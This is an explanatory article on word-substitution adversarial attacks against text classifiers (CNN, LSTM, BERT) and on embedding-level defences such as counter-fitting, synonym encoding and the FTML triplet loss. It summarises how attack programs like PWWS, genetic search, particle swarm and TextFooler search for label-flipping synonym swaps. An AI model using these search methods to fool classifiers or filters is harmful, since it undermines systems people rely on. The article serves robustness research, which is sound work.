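# Triplet losses that make word embeddings robust to synonym-substitution attacks

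## How swapping a word for a synonym changes a classifier's answer

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of labels. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and swapping a few words for near-synonyms can often change the label they assign, even though the text still means much the same to a person. This weakness has persisted through several generations of models. Bouri and Saoud (2025) note in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* that large language models also show it when used as classifiers, and Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) still describe word substitution as difficult to defend against in *S-GBT*.

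One type of defence changes the word embedding, the table that gives each word a vector of numbers and forms the first layer of a text model. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) proposes Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML), which trains this table with a triplet loss. The loss falls when synonyms' vectors move together and other words' vectors move apart. Following one sentence through a classifier shows why the distances between word vectors matter.

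### From words to vectors to a label

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from IMDB, a standard collection of 50,000 film reviews. The review includes the sentence "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors," and the researchers' classifier labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. They then replaced "terrible" with "horrific" in the first two places and "horrifying" in the third. Later in the review, they changed "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". After these changes, the classifier labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence.

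The classifier first looks up each word in its embedding table. In many of the models in this literature, each word's row in the table holds 300 numbers. These start out as GloVe vectors, a public set computed from how often words occur together in a large body of text. The first five words, "This movie had terrible acting", become five vectors of 300 numbers each.

The later layers combine these vectors. The simplest design, one of the models in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), averages the word vectors and passes the average through two more layers. A convolutional network (CNN) instead computes features from short runs of neighbouring words. An LSTM processes the words in order and carries a running state from one to the next. BERT, a larger network first trained on general text and then adapted to classification, adds information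 about each word's position. In every design, the last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the answer.

After the lookup, "horrific" affects the answer only through its row in the table. If that row differs a great deal from the row for "terrible", the rest of the network receives a very different input, and it has no other information showing that the two words are close in meaning.

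### The attack and its list of synonyms

Write a text as x = ⟨w₁, …, wₙ⟩, let f(x) be the classifier's label and y the correct one, and let S(w) be the synonym set of a word w, meaning the words that may replace it. A word-substitution attack starts from a text that the classifier gets right and searches for a second text x′ = ⟨w₁′, …, wₙ′⟩ that meets three conditions:

- each wᵢ′ is either the original word wᵢ or a member of S(wᵢ);
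- f(x′) ≠ f(x) = y;
- the share of positions at which x and x′ differ stays below a limit ε.

The attacker may not insert, delete or reorder anything. Limits on the share of changed words vary. Alzantot and colleagues allowed 20% for film reviews, and *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) allowed 25%.

An attacker can replace w only with a word in S(w). The usual definition of S(w) comes from Alzantot and colleagues, and both Jia's group and Yang's build on it. S(w) contains the k = 8 words nearest to w, excluding any that are more than a Euclidean distance of δ = 0.5 away. Distances are measured between GloVe vectors after counter-fitting, which moves synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart. Nearly half of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used have no neighbour that close, so an attacker cannot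 replace them. Some words in S(w) are also poor substitutes in context.

The counter-fitted space only supplies the list of synonyms. The classifier computes with its own embedding, which usually starts from ordinary GloVe vectors and then changes during training. Two words can therefore lie within 0.5 of each other in the counter-fitted space but far apart in the classifier's embedding. Yang and colleagues report an average distance of 8.54 between words in the GloVe vectors with which they initialise their CNN and LSTM. The ratio of that average to the 0.5 threshold is meaningless because the two are measured in different spaces, but the average does show how much room synonyms have to lie far apart.

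### How attackers search

There are too many variants to try them all. A ten-word sentence with eight synonyms per word has 9¹⁰ variants, about 3.5 billion, and Jia and colleagues put the median for an IMDB review at 10³¹. Attack programs therefore test only selected variants, and five of these programs recur throughout this field.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, a greedy search. For each word, PWWS finds the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It then ranks the words by that drop, weighted by how much the probability falls when an "unknown" marker replaces the word. It swaps words in ranked order until the label changes, which on IMDB meant replacing under 4% of the words on average.

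The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of 60 altered sentences and scores each by the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label. High-scoring sentences become parents. A child takes each of its words at random from one of two parents, and then one more word is swapped for a synonym. The attack succeeded on 97% of the IMDB reviews the researchers tried, compared with 52% for a greedy version that made the same kind of swap without a population.

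*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) adapts particle swarm optimisation (PSO), a search method inspired by flocks of birds. Each particle is a sentence, and its "velocity" sets how likely each word is to change. Each particle moves towards the best sentence it has found and the best the whole swarm has found, and random swaps keep the search from settling too early.

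All three of these programs need the classifier's confidence scores. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes a hard-label attack (HLA) that needs only the predicted label. HLA makes random synonym swaps, in up to 30% of positions, until the label changes. It then restores as many original words as it can without changing the label back, and finishes with a genetic search for the misclassified version closest in meaning to the original.

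*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an attack that deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's score changes, then targets the most influential words first. For each word, it considers up to 50 near neighbours from the counter-fitted space and keeps those that match the original's part of speech and leave the sentence's meaning similar, as judged by a separate sentence-comparison model. Without the ranking, changing the same share of words at random positions reduced BERT's accuracy on a set of short film reviews only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack.

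Two measurements summarise the damage. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Yang and colleagues measured both for models with no defence, using the full IMDB test set for clean accuracy and 1,000 random test reviews for each attack. They used the same k and δ in all their experiments.

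| Model without defence (IMDB, accuracy in %) | Clean | PWWS | Genetic | PSO | HLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 89.7 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 17.7 |
| LSTM | 89.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| BERT | 92.4 | 16.6 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 8.2 |

No single attack is the strongest against every model. PWWS does the most damage to the CNN and the LSTM but the least to BERT, whose accuracy particle swarm reduces to almost zero. Because a model that survives one search may fall to another, Jia and colleagues treat accuracy under an attack as an upper limit on the share of texts that the model gets right under every allowed substitution. Certified robust accuracy is a lower limit on that share, since it counts only the texts for which there is a proof that no allowed substitution changes the answer. The two limits can be far apart. One CNN that Jia and colleagues trained on randomly altered reviews kept 35.2%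 accuracy under the genetic attack, but its certified robust accuracy was 0.3%.

### Distance times sensitivity

Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to a mismatch between how similar two texts are in wording and how close they are after the embedding layer. The original review and its altered version differ by only a few words, but their embeddings may be far apart, so the later layers may give them different labels.

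An inequality makes this exact. Let g be a score that the network computes from its input vectors, and let L be the network's sensitivity, the most that g can change per unit of change in those vectors (mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant). For any two inputs v and v′,

|g(v′) − g(v)| ≤ L × ‖v′ − v‖.

In words, the change in output is at most the sensitivity times the distance moved. *Text-CRS* (2023), a framework for proving the robustness of text models, uses the inequality in this form, with L as an upper bound on the size of the score's gradient. As *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains, the usual constant does not apply directly to raw text, because text is a sequence of separate symbols. The embedding represents words as vectors, so the distance between them can be measured.

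A toy example with vectors of two numbers shows the bound at work. Hold the other four words of "This movie had terrible acting" fixed, and suppose that the score depends on the vector (a, b) in the fourth position as

g = 0.6a + 0.8b − 3.4,

with a score above zero meaning "positive". The sensitivity is the length of (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly 1. The word vectors here are invented.

| Word in fourth position | Vector | Distance from "terrible" | Score | Label |
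|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | (1, 1) | 0 | −2.0 | negative |
| horrific | (4, 5) | 5 | +3.0 | positive |
| dreadful | (5, −2) | 5 | −2.0 | negative |
| wonderful | (1, 7) | 6 | +2.8 | positive |

The score for "terrible" is 2 below the boundary, so if the classifier's sensitivity L is 1, no word closer than 2 can flip the label. The safe distance is the gap to the boundary divided by L. *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (2023) traces this relation to Hein and Andriushchenko, who showed in 2017 that the smallest input change that can alter a network's decision has a lower bound inversely proportional to the network's Lipschitz constant. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) likewise measures robustness to word substitution as a distance in the embedding space.

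"Horrific" and "dreadful" both lie 5 away from "terrible", well outside the safe distance, but only the swap to "horrific" flips the label. That swap follows the direction in which the score climbs fastest, whereas the swap to "dreadful" runs at right angles to it and leaves the score unchanged. A large distance therefore permits a wrong answer without guaranteeing one. This does little to protect the classifier, because an attacker with eight candidates for each of several dozen words needs only a few that point the wrong way. Wang and colleagues built an attack on this observation. They estimate the effect of each swap by multiplying the displacement by the gradient in that direction, and pick the swap with the largest product. Their program was about 20 times faster than the fastest earlier attack.

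The effects of several swaps can add up. If four words each move by 0.6, and the network is equally sensitive in each position, the score can shift by as much as 2.4. That is enough to cross the boundary in the toy example, although no single swap is. In an ordinarily trained CNN, Jia and colleagues saw one review flip from negative to positive when "found" became "discovered", while another needed 15 changed words. In their averaging model, where the network's input is the mean of the word vectors, the bound depends on the average distance moved across the whole text, so a longer review gives the attacker more words to change, but each change has less effect.

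A defender can shrink either factor of the product, the distance or the sensitivity. Moving "horrific" to (1.3, 1.4) shortens its distance from "terrible" to 0.5 and changes its score to −1.5. Alternatively, the defender can keep the original vectors and lower the sensitivity to 0.3 by replacing the weights 0.6 and 0.8 with 0.18 and 0.24, with a constant that keeps "terrible" at −2. "Horrific" then scores −0.5, but "wonderful" scores −0.56, so the classifier gets an easy case wrong. A less sensitive network loses clean accuracy unless words that call for different labels lie further apart.

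Bouri and Saoud aim to make the network less sensitive to changes in its input. They bound how fast each output can change along each input coordinate, so the output's total change is at most the sum, over coordinates, of the bound times the distance moved along that coordinate. They add these bounds to the training loss. Bouri and colleagues also bound how quickly those rates change, which adds a term that depends on the square of the distance.

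A single value of L can be very pessimistic in practice, since it must hold for the worst pair of inputs. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) distinguishes a global constant, which holds for any two texts, from a local one, which holds only around a given text but gives a tighter guarantee there. The paper counts edits between texts instead of measuring distances between vectors, but the same distinction applies to word vectors. A classifier may be very sensitive near one review and barely sensitive near another, so a substitution that moves a word vector the same distance in both is more likely to change the answer for the first.

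### Metric learning and the triplet loss

Shortening the distances between synonyms does not by itself make a classifier robust. If every vector in the embedding table is divided by ten, all synonyms are ten times closer, but training can multiply the next layer's weights by ten and recover the same classifier, with the same weak points. A defender therefore needs to shorten the distance between synonyms relative to the distance between words that the network must tell apart. In the toy example, "horrific" is nearer to "wonderful" (3.6) than to "terrible" (5), which a defender would want to reverse.

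Metric learning is the general name for training that sets the distances between vectors so that similar items are close and dissimilar ones far apart. A common tool for it is the triplet loss, which takes an anchor, a positive (an item that ought to be close to the anchor) and a negative (an item that ought to be far from it):

loss = max( d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + α, 0 ).

Here d is a distance and α, the margin, is how much further the negative should be from the anchor than the positive is. If the anchor is "terrible", the positive is "horrific", the negative is "wonderful" and α = 3, the loss is 5 − 6 + 3 = 2. This is above zero, so a training step will move "horrific" closer to "terrible" and "wonderful" further from it. Once "horrific" has reached (1.3, 1.4), the sum is 0.5 − 6 + 3 = −2.5, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer affects training.

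The negative and the margin prevent the loss from being minimized by placing every word at the same point. A loss that only pulled synonyms together could reach its minimum this way, which would stop substitution attacks but also make classification impossible. With the triplet loss, placing every word at the same point gives a loss of 0 − 0 + 3 = 3, which is higher than the loss for the untrained vectors.

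However, the loss controls the difference between the two distances, while the bound on the classifier's output depends on the synonym's distance itself. If training had left "horrific" at a distance of 5 and moved "wonderful" out to 8, the loss would also have been zero (5 − 8 + 3), but the swap would still have flipped the label. A defence against substitution therefore needs to keep the synonym's distance small.

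A triplet loss can compare whole texts or single words. Yang and colleagues begin with whole texts, using the original review as the anchor, a version with swapped synonyms as the positive, and another review as the negative. The most useful positives are the variants an attacker would find, but finding them means searching among those 10³¹ variants again for every review in the training set. Comparing single words avoids this search, because each word has at most eight listed synonyms. If every word lies close to all of its synonyms, every variant of a text lies close to the original.

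## Earlier methods: counter-fitted word vectors and shared codes for synonyms

A triplet loss on single words needs a list of synonyms. Ordinary word vectors are a poor source for this list because they place many antonyms as close together as synonyms. Counter-fitting, published in 2016, corrects for this, and the synonym lists described earlier are based on it. Some defences use such a list to give all the words in a group of synonyms one shared code, which removes the distance between them. However, words with different meanings can end up with the same code.

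### Why opposites get similar vectors

GloVe and similar methods learn a word's vector from the words that appear around it, so two words that appear in the same surroundings get similar vectors. Opposites often do, as in the example "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" from *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that the word nearest to "east" among the GloVe vectors is "west". The words nearest to "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", so they include two words, "cheaper" and "inexpensive", that mean roughly the opposite.

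Newer embeddings have the same problem. In *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, Luisto (2026) measured the cosine similarity of synonym and antonym pairs in embeddings ranging from GloVe to recent OpenAI models. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Its distribution looked much the same for synonyms as for antonyms. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) built a graph of synonyms among 15 million Turkish terms and report that raising the similarity threshold often fails to keep antonyms out.

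Language models encode the difference between synonyms and antonyms, but detecting it takes more than measuring the distance between word vectors. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. At the best layer, these classifiers recognised 98% of antonym pairs and 74% of synonym pairs.

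An attacker who chose substitutes by their closeness in GloVe could replace "expensive" with "inexpensive" and count the changed label as a success, although a human reader would change the label too. A defender who moved the vectors for those two words closer together would train the classifier to ignore a real difference in meaning.

### Counter-fitting

Counter-fitting starts from finished word vectors and adjusts them to fit a list of known synonyms and antonyms. Mrkšić's group took 31,828 synonym pairs from PPDB, a database of paraphrases that software extracted from translated texts, and 12,802 antonym pairs from PPDB and WordNet, a hand-built lexical database. Write v for a word's original vector, v′ for its adjusted one, and d for 1 minus the cosine similarity. The loss is the sum of three terms, to which the researchers gave equal weight:

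- **Repel antonyms:** for each antonym pair (u, w), add max(0, δ − d(u′, w′)), with δ = 1.
- **Attract synonyms:** for each synonym pair (u, w), add max(0, d(u′, w′) − γ), with γ = 0.
- **Preserve the neighbourhood:** for each word i and each word j that began within 0.2 of it, add max(0, d(i′, j′) − d(i, j)).

If "expensive" and "inexpensive" start at a distance of 0.3, they contribute 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 to the loss, and this contribution falls to zero once their vectors are at right angles. A synonym pair at a distance of 0.4 contributes 0.4, which falls to zero only when the two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Without the preservation term, each listed word would move without its unlisted neighbours. This term penalises only increases in distance, so a neighbour that goes from 0.15 to 0.25 away adds 0.10, while one that moves closer adds nothing. The procedure takes under two minutes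 on a laptop.

After counter-fitting, the words nearest to "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Mrkšić and colleagues also tested the vectors on SimLex-999, 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning, giving low ratings to words that are merely associated. The score is the rank correlation between the human ratings and the vector similarities. Counter-fitting raised it from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram-SL999, vectors trained on paraphrases. The Paragram result deserves little weight, because the creators of those vectors had tuned their settings on SimLex-999, as several of the same researchers acknowledged a year later.

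Most of the gain for GloVe came from the antonyms. WordNet's antonyms alone brought the score to 0.52, compared with 0.46 for PPDB's synonyms alone. Counter-fitting also fixed eight of the 17 pairs that the Paragram vectors had ranked badly wrong, including five that were on neither the synonym list nor the antonym list. It left some pairs, such as "bride" and "groom", too close together. A score of 0.58 is also well below the 0.78 that individual human raters average against the combined ratings, so a synonym list made from these vectors will contain mistakes.

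ATTRACT-REPEL, which Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*, introduced, made two changes. Counter-fitting pulls a synonym pair together without regard to where other words are. ATTRACT-REPEL compares the pair with a third word, the one closest to an item of the pair among the other words in the current training batch:

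max(0, δ + sim(word, third word) − sim(word, synonym)).

This is the triplet loss with similarities in place of distances. The second change replaced the neighbourhood term with a plain penalty on how far each vector moves from its starting point. With the same English word lists, ATTRACT-REPEL reached 0.65 on a re-scored version of SimLex-999, and counter-fitting reached 0.50. Even vectors that started out random reached 0.54, which shows that much of the result comes from the lists.

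Research on substitution attacks nevertheless kept using the 2016 method, which supplies synonyms to attacks such as TextFooler and to defences such as FTML. When an attack and a defence use the same list, the test measures protection only against substitutes the defender already knew about, not against synonyms the list omits. It also counts bad substitutes as valid. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists 30 candidates that counter-fitted GloVe vectors supply for "On", including "Circa", "Days", "Relation", the French "Sur" and the Spanish "Sobre".

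### The Synonym Encoding Method

If a classifier receives the same input for two words, swapping them cannot change its output. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea in the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), which uses a lookup table to replace each word with a code that is itself a word before the text reaches the model. The network is unchanged and is trained as usual on the encoded texts.

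To build the table, SEM sorts the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word and goes through it once. A word's neighbours are the 10 nearest words, at most, within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted GloVe space. For each word in turn:

1. If the word already has a code, skip it.
2. If some of its neighbours have codes, give it the code of the closest one.
3. If none has a code, let the word be its own code.
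4. Pass the word's code on to every neighbour that still lacks one.

The method encodes words from most to least frequent, so a cluster usually takes its most common member as its code. If "terrible" is more common than "horrific" and "horrifying", and both are among its neighbours, the altered film review from the previous section turns back into the original at those three positions. The distance in the earlier inequality is then zero there, so the network's sensitivity no longer matters.

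In tests on 200 film reviews per attack, SEM raised a CNN's accuracy under PWWS from 4.4% to 71.1% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews by about two points. A substitute that shares its word's code cannot change the CNN's answer. PWWS still changed some answers, so some listed synonyms must have had different codes. Yang and colleagues later measured lower robustness for SEM when they allowed attackers more synonyms per word.

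The order of the pass affects how often this happens. Wang and colleagues tried sorting only the most frequent words and shuffling the rest. Shuffling the entire vocabulary barely changed accuracy on unaltered reviews but made the models much easier to attack. Sorting the top 5,000 words was enough to restore good robustness for the CNN and the LSTMs, and sorting the top 400 was enough for BERT. When they varied the distance limit from 0 to 1.2, accuracy under attack peaked at a limit of 0.5 and then declined, which they attribute to clusters taking in words with other meanings.

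### Chains of synonyms and words with two meanings

Synonymy is not transitive: A can be a synonym of B, and B of C, without A being a synonym of C. Giving every word in a cluster the same code ignores this. Suppose "shoddy", "cheap" and "inexpensive" lie on a line at the invented positions 0, 0.4 and 0.8. "Cheap" is within 0.5 of both other words, but "shoddy" and "inexpensive" are 0.8 apart, so neither is on the other's synonym list. If "cheap" is the most common of the three, SEM reaches it first, encodes it as itself and gives both neighbours the same code. The classifier then receives the same input for "a shoddy phone" and "an inexpensive phone".

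A different order would not help. If SEM started with "shoddy", "cheap" would get that code, and "inexpensive" would later get it from "cheap". With a chain of four words, A–B–C–D, the order determines which of two mistakes SEM makes. Starting at A and moving along the chain gives all four words the code A, although A and D may have little in common. Starting with A and then D gives B the code A and C the code D, so the synonyms B and C have different codes and an attacker can still exploit the swap between them.

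Longer chains of synonyms can connect words with very different meanings. Tosun and colleagues describe one in Turkish that runs from "hot" through "spicy" and "pain" to "depression". *Fighting with the Sparsity of Synonymy Dictionaries* (2017) tested transitivity by adding new synonym pairs to Russian dictionaries wherever chains of existing pairs connected two words. The method found good pairs, such as the Russian for "show up" and "appear", but also paired "boss" with "tsar" and "cue" with "whip". It gave usable results only with the shortest chains, and only when at least five separate chains joined the same two words.

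Some models assume that synonymy is transitive, including the one in *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019), which separates synonyms from antonyms well. But deciding whether two words are synonyms or antonyms is a much easier test than following a chain of synonyms, because the words at the two ends of a chain are usually neither.

Requiring more overlap can break chains of synonyms. In the first stage of the method that Tosun and colleagues use, a word joins a cluster only if more than 51% of the cluster's members are its synonyms. "Shoddy" is a synonym of "cheap" but not of "inexpensive", so it matches only 50% of the cluster {cheap, inexpensive} and is left out. "Shoddy" and "cheap" then have different codes even though they are synonyms.

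Words with several meanings cause many of these chains. "Cheap" connects "shoddy" to "inexpensive" because it can mean either. The Turkish word "yüz", which means both "face" and "100", would connect two groups with nothing in common. A table like SEM's gives each word the same code in every sentence, so it must either merge the groups or cut the word off from one of them. Yang and colleagues found that SEM gave "substantial", which belongs to two sets of synonyms, the code of one set and lost its link to the other.

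Wang and colleagues anticipated the objection that synonyms in one context may not be synonyms in another. They replaced a random 10% of the words in a set of news articles with arbitrary dictionary words, and the accuracy of an ordinary CNN classifying the articles by topic fell by only 2.4%. They concluded that classifiers tolerate this kind of interference. The test is a fairly weak answer to the objection because random replacements rarely hit the few words that determine a label, whereas a shared code removes the distinction between its words every time they appear. News articles also contain many words that indicate their topic, while the label of a short product review may depend on whether the writer chose "shoddy" or "inexpensive".

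### Stability and fidelity

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes the tradeoff in merging words under shared codes as one between stability and fidelity. Stability is how consistently an encoding gives a sentence and all its permitted alterations the same code. Fidelity is how well a model can still do its task from the codes alone. If all words share one code, the encoding is perfectly stable but useless. Giving each word its own code keeps all the information but offers no protection.

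Their own defence is against typing errors, but they note that the framework extends easily to synonyms. For a set of clusters, they define

Stab = −Σ ρ(w) × (number of different codes that w and its alterations can receive),

Fid = −Σ ρ(w) × ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²,

where ρ(w) is the word's frequency, v(w) is a vector with a 1 in that word's own position and 0 elsewhere, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over the word's cluster. Both scores are better the higher they are. If "cheap", "inexpensive" and "shoddy" make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the occurrences of the three words, the formulas give:

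| Clusters | Stability | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All three words together | −1.0 | −0.46 |
| "Cheap" with "inexpensive", "shoddy" alone | −1.8 | −0.31 |
| Each word alone | −2.7 | 0 |

Whenever the value in one column rises, the value in the other falls. The fidelity score, however, depends only on word frequency. Merging "cheap" with "inexpensive" lowers the score exactly as much as merging it with an equally common but unrelated word. Jones's group chose this measure so that one set of codes could be used for many tasks, but it does not account for the fact that "shoddy" and "inexpensive" tend to indicate opposite labels.

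They compared two ways of forming clusters. One links all words that share a possible typo and turns each connected chain into a cluster, which maximises stability. It puts "at" and "about" together although they share no possible typo. The other starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that most improve a weighted sum of the two scores, until no merger increases it. With BERT on six language tasks, the chained clusters gave an average accuracy of 72.7% on unaltered text and 70.0% against every permitted typo. The balanced clusters gave 76.1% and 71.3%. Giving up some stability therefore improved even the worst-case accuracy, because a sentence counts as robustly correct only if the model also gets the unaltered version right.

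These worst-case figures are exact because most sentences had fewer than nine possible encodings, so Jones and colleagues could run the classifier on all of them. The same exhaustive check works for any defence that merges words, provided few of a text's words have substitutes in other clusters.

### Changing vectors instead of merging words

A defence can also leave the words distinct and alter only their vectors. Alshemali and Kalita (2020), in *Generalization to Mitigate Synonym Substitution Attacks*, do this when the classifier is already trained and a text arrives. They first misspell each word in turn, so that the model no longer recognises it, and pick the five words whose loss changes the prediction most. For each of the five they look up synonyms in WordNet and replace the word's vector with the average of its synonyms' vectors:

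E(word) = (1/m) × Σ E(synonymᵢ), with i running from 1 to m.

The classifier makes one prediction for each of the five replacements, and the majority decides. The method doesn't use clusters, so it doesn't force "shoddy" and "inexpensive" together, but it doesn't force true synonyms to have the same vector either. The important words had 2.15 synonyms on average, and if two words are each other's only synonym, the formula swaps their vectors.

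On 1,280 film reviews, the defence raised a CNN's accuracy from 24.6% to 68.0% under PWWS and from 35.0% to 74.2% under the genetic attack. It also raised accuracy on unaltered reviews from 76.5% to 80.0%, which is unusual for a defence. But the undefended models were weak, and the defence might not improve good ones. In the SEM experiments, an undefended CNN of the same design scored 88.7% on the same collection of reviews. The gap is wider for BERT on news articles, where the undefended model scored 65.6%, compared with 94.6% in the SEM experiments.

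The size of the gain under attack is also hard to explain by averaging alone, because each of the five predictions replaces only one word and leaves every other altered word in the text. The gain more likely arises because Alshemali and Kalita appear to have generated the altered reviews against the undefended models and then applied the defence to them. PWWS stops as soon as the label changes, so its texts tend to lie just across the decision boundary, where almost any change may restore the original label. An attacker who could query the defended classifier would keep substituting words past that point.

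Training the vectors themselves avoids the choice between merging words and separating them. If "shoddy" and "inexpensive" each lie within a distance r of "cheap", they can be up to 2r apart. Shared codes set r to zero, so all three words fall on one point. With a small r above zero, a swap moves the input only slightly, and the classifier can still distinguish "shoddy" from "inexpensive".

How much room this leaves in practice varies by word. Yang and colleagues found that after FTML training, "substantial" was an average distance of 0.0004 from one of its two sets of synonyms, 3.85 from the other, and 6.69 from an unrelated set. The vectors therefore keep "substantial" closer to its second set of synonyms than to unrelated words, a relation that SEM's codes had removed. But replacing "substantial" with a synonym from that second set still moves the input, on average, more than half as far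 as replacing it with an unrelated word.

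## Fast Triplet Metric Learning: the loss and how it is trained

FTML trains a classifier in the usual way and adds a second loss that acts only on the embedding table. This loss pulls each word's vector towards the vectors of its listed synonyms and pushes it away from those of randomly chosen words. The method needs little compute because it doesn't run an attack program during training.

### From whole texts to single words

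Yang and colleagues start from a triplet loss on whole texts. The positive for each training text is a damaging version of it, and the number of versions to search grows exponentially with the length of the text. If every word has eight synonyms, a text of n words has 9ⁿ versions, counting the original, which is about 3.5 billion for ten words and 12 quintillion for twenty. The largest count that Jia and colleagues give for an IMDB review is 10²⁷¹.

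Substituting synonyms at random is easy, but most random substitutions barely affect the network's output, so it learns little from them. An attack program finds more damaging substitutions. However, each training step changes the network, and substitutions that caused an error before may not cause one afterwards, so the program would have to search again each time the text was used in training.

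Comparing single words avoids this search. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) reports that the average IMDB review has 239 words. With at most eight synonyms per word, a review of that length has at most 1,912 distances between a word and a synonym.

Keeping these distances small also limits how far an attacker can move a whole text, represented by its word vectors joined end to end into one vector. If every word lies within a distance r of all its synonyms, swapping m words moves the text's vector by at most r√m. An attacker who may change 25% of a 239-word review can swap up to 59 words, which moves the review by at most 7.7r. This limit covers every allowed version of the review, including those that no attack program would find.

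The loss on whole texts also keeps each text away from other texts. The word-level method approximates this by pushing unrelated words apart, so that two texts with unrelated words in the same positions are also far apart.

### The loss for one word

Let S(w) be the synonym set of a word w, and let N be a set of words drawn at random from the vocabulary. The FTML loss for w is

loss(w) = mean of d(w, w′) over S(w) − mean of min( d(w, w̃), α ) over N + α,

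where w′ is a synonym, w̃ is a random word, α is the margin and d is the Euclidean distance between two rows of the embedding table. A random word's distance counts only up to α, so moving it any further away does not lower the loss.

Because α − min(d, α) equals max(α − d, 0), the same loss can be written as a sum of two parts:

loss(w) = mean of d(w, w′) over S(w) + mean of max( α − d(w, w̃), 0 ) over N.

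The pulling term is the average distance from w to its synonyms. The pushing term is the average amount by which the distances from w to the randomly sampled words fall short of α. Neither term can be negative, so the loss is zero only when every synonym has the same vector as w and every sampled word is at least α away.

Suppose w is "kids", with the synonyms "youngsters" at a distance of 4 and "children" at a distance of 2. The random words are "copper" at 5 and "Tuesday" at 9, and α is 6. The synonyms' mean distance is 3. The random words' distances are capped at α, so they count as 5 and 6, which average 5.5. The loss is therefore 3 − 5.5 + 6 = 3.5. In the second form, the pulling term is 3 and the pushing term is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

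The table shows the effect of one plain gradient step of size 0.2 on these words, using invented coordinates and ignoring the classification loss. "Youngsters", "children" and "copper" are each subject to one force with a weight of one half, so each moves by 0.1. All three forces also act on "kids" and together move it by about 0.24.

| Word | Before | After | Distance from "kids" |
|---|---|---|---|
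| kids | (0, 0) | (0.16, 0.18) | – |
| youngsters | (4, 0) | (3.9, 0) | 4 → 3.74 |
| children | (0, 2) | (0, 1.9) | 2 → 1.73 |
| copper | (−3, −4) | (−3.06, −4.08) | 5 → 5.34 |
| Tuesday | (0, −9) | (0, −9) | 9 → 9.18 |

The step moves "kids" towards both synonyms and away from "copper". "Tuesday" is already more than 6 away and stays where it is, so its distance from "kids" grows only because "kids" moves. After the step, the loss is about 3.07.

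### A pull that continues to zero

The standard triplet loss is zero once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) used this loss to train *FaceNet*, a face-recognition system, and noted that triplets that already meet this condition contribute nothing to training. With synonyms at distance 3, random words at distance 9 and α = 6, the standard loss is 3 − 9 + 6 = 0. FTML's loss for the same distances is 3 − 6 + 6 = 3, and it falls only if the synonyms move closer.

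The standard loss can even reach zero while synonyms move apart. If synonyms are 3 apart and random words are 7 apart, the standard loss is 2. Multiplying every vector by 1.5 increases these distances to 4.5 and 10.5, which reduces the standard loss to zero but raises FTML's loss from 3 to 4.5.

Despite its name, FTML's loss is therefore closer to an older loss on pairs, which Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006) introduced in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*. For a pair at distance d and a margin m, their contrastive loss is

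- ½d² if the two items are similar;
- ½ max(0, m − d)² if they are dissimilar.

They compare the loss to a system of springs. Springs between similar items pull them together until the distance is zero, while springs between dissimilar items push them apart only when they are closer than m.

FTML uses plain distances in its loss, whereas Hadsell and colleagues use squared distances. The gradient of a squared distance shrinks in proportion to the distance, so training barely pulls nearly identical items together. With plain distances, the gradient has a constant size, so training pulls synonyms 0.01 apart as strongly as synonyms 5 apart and can close the last small gaps between them.

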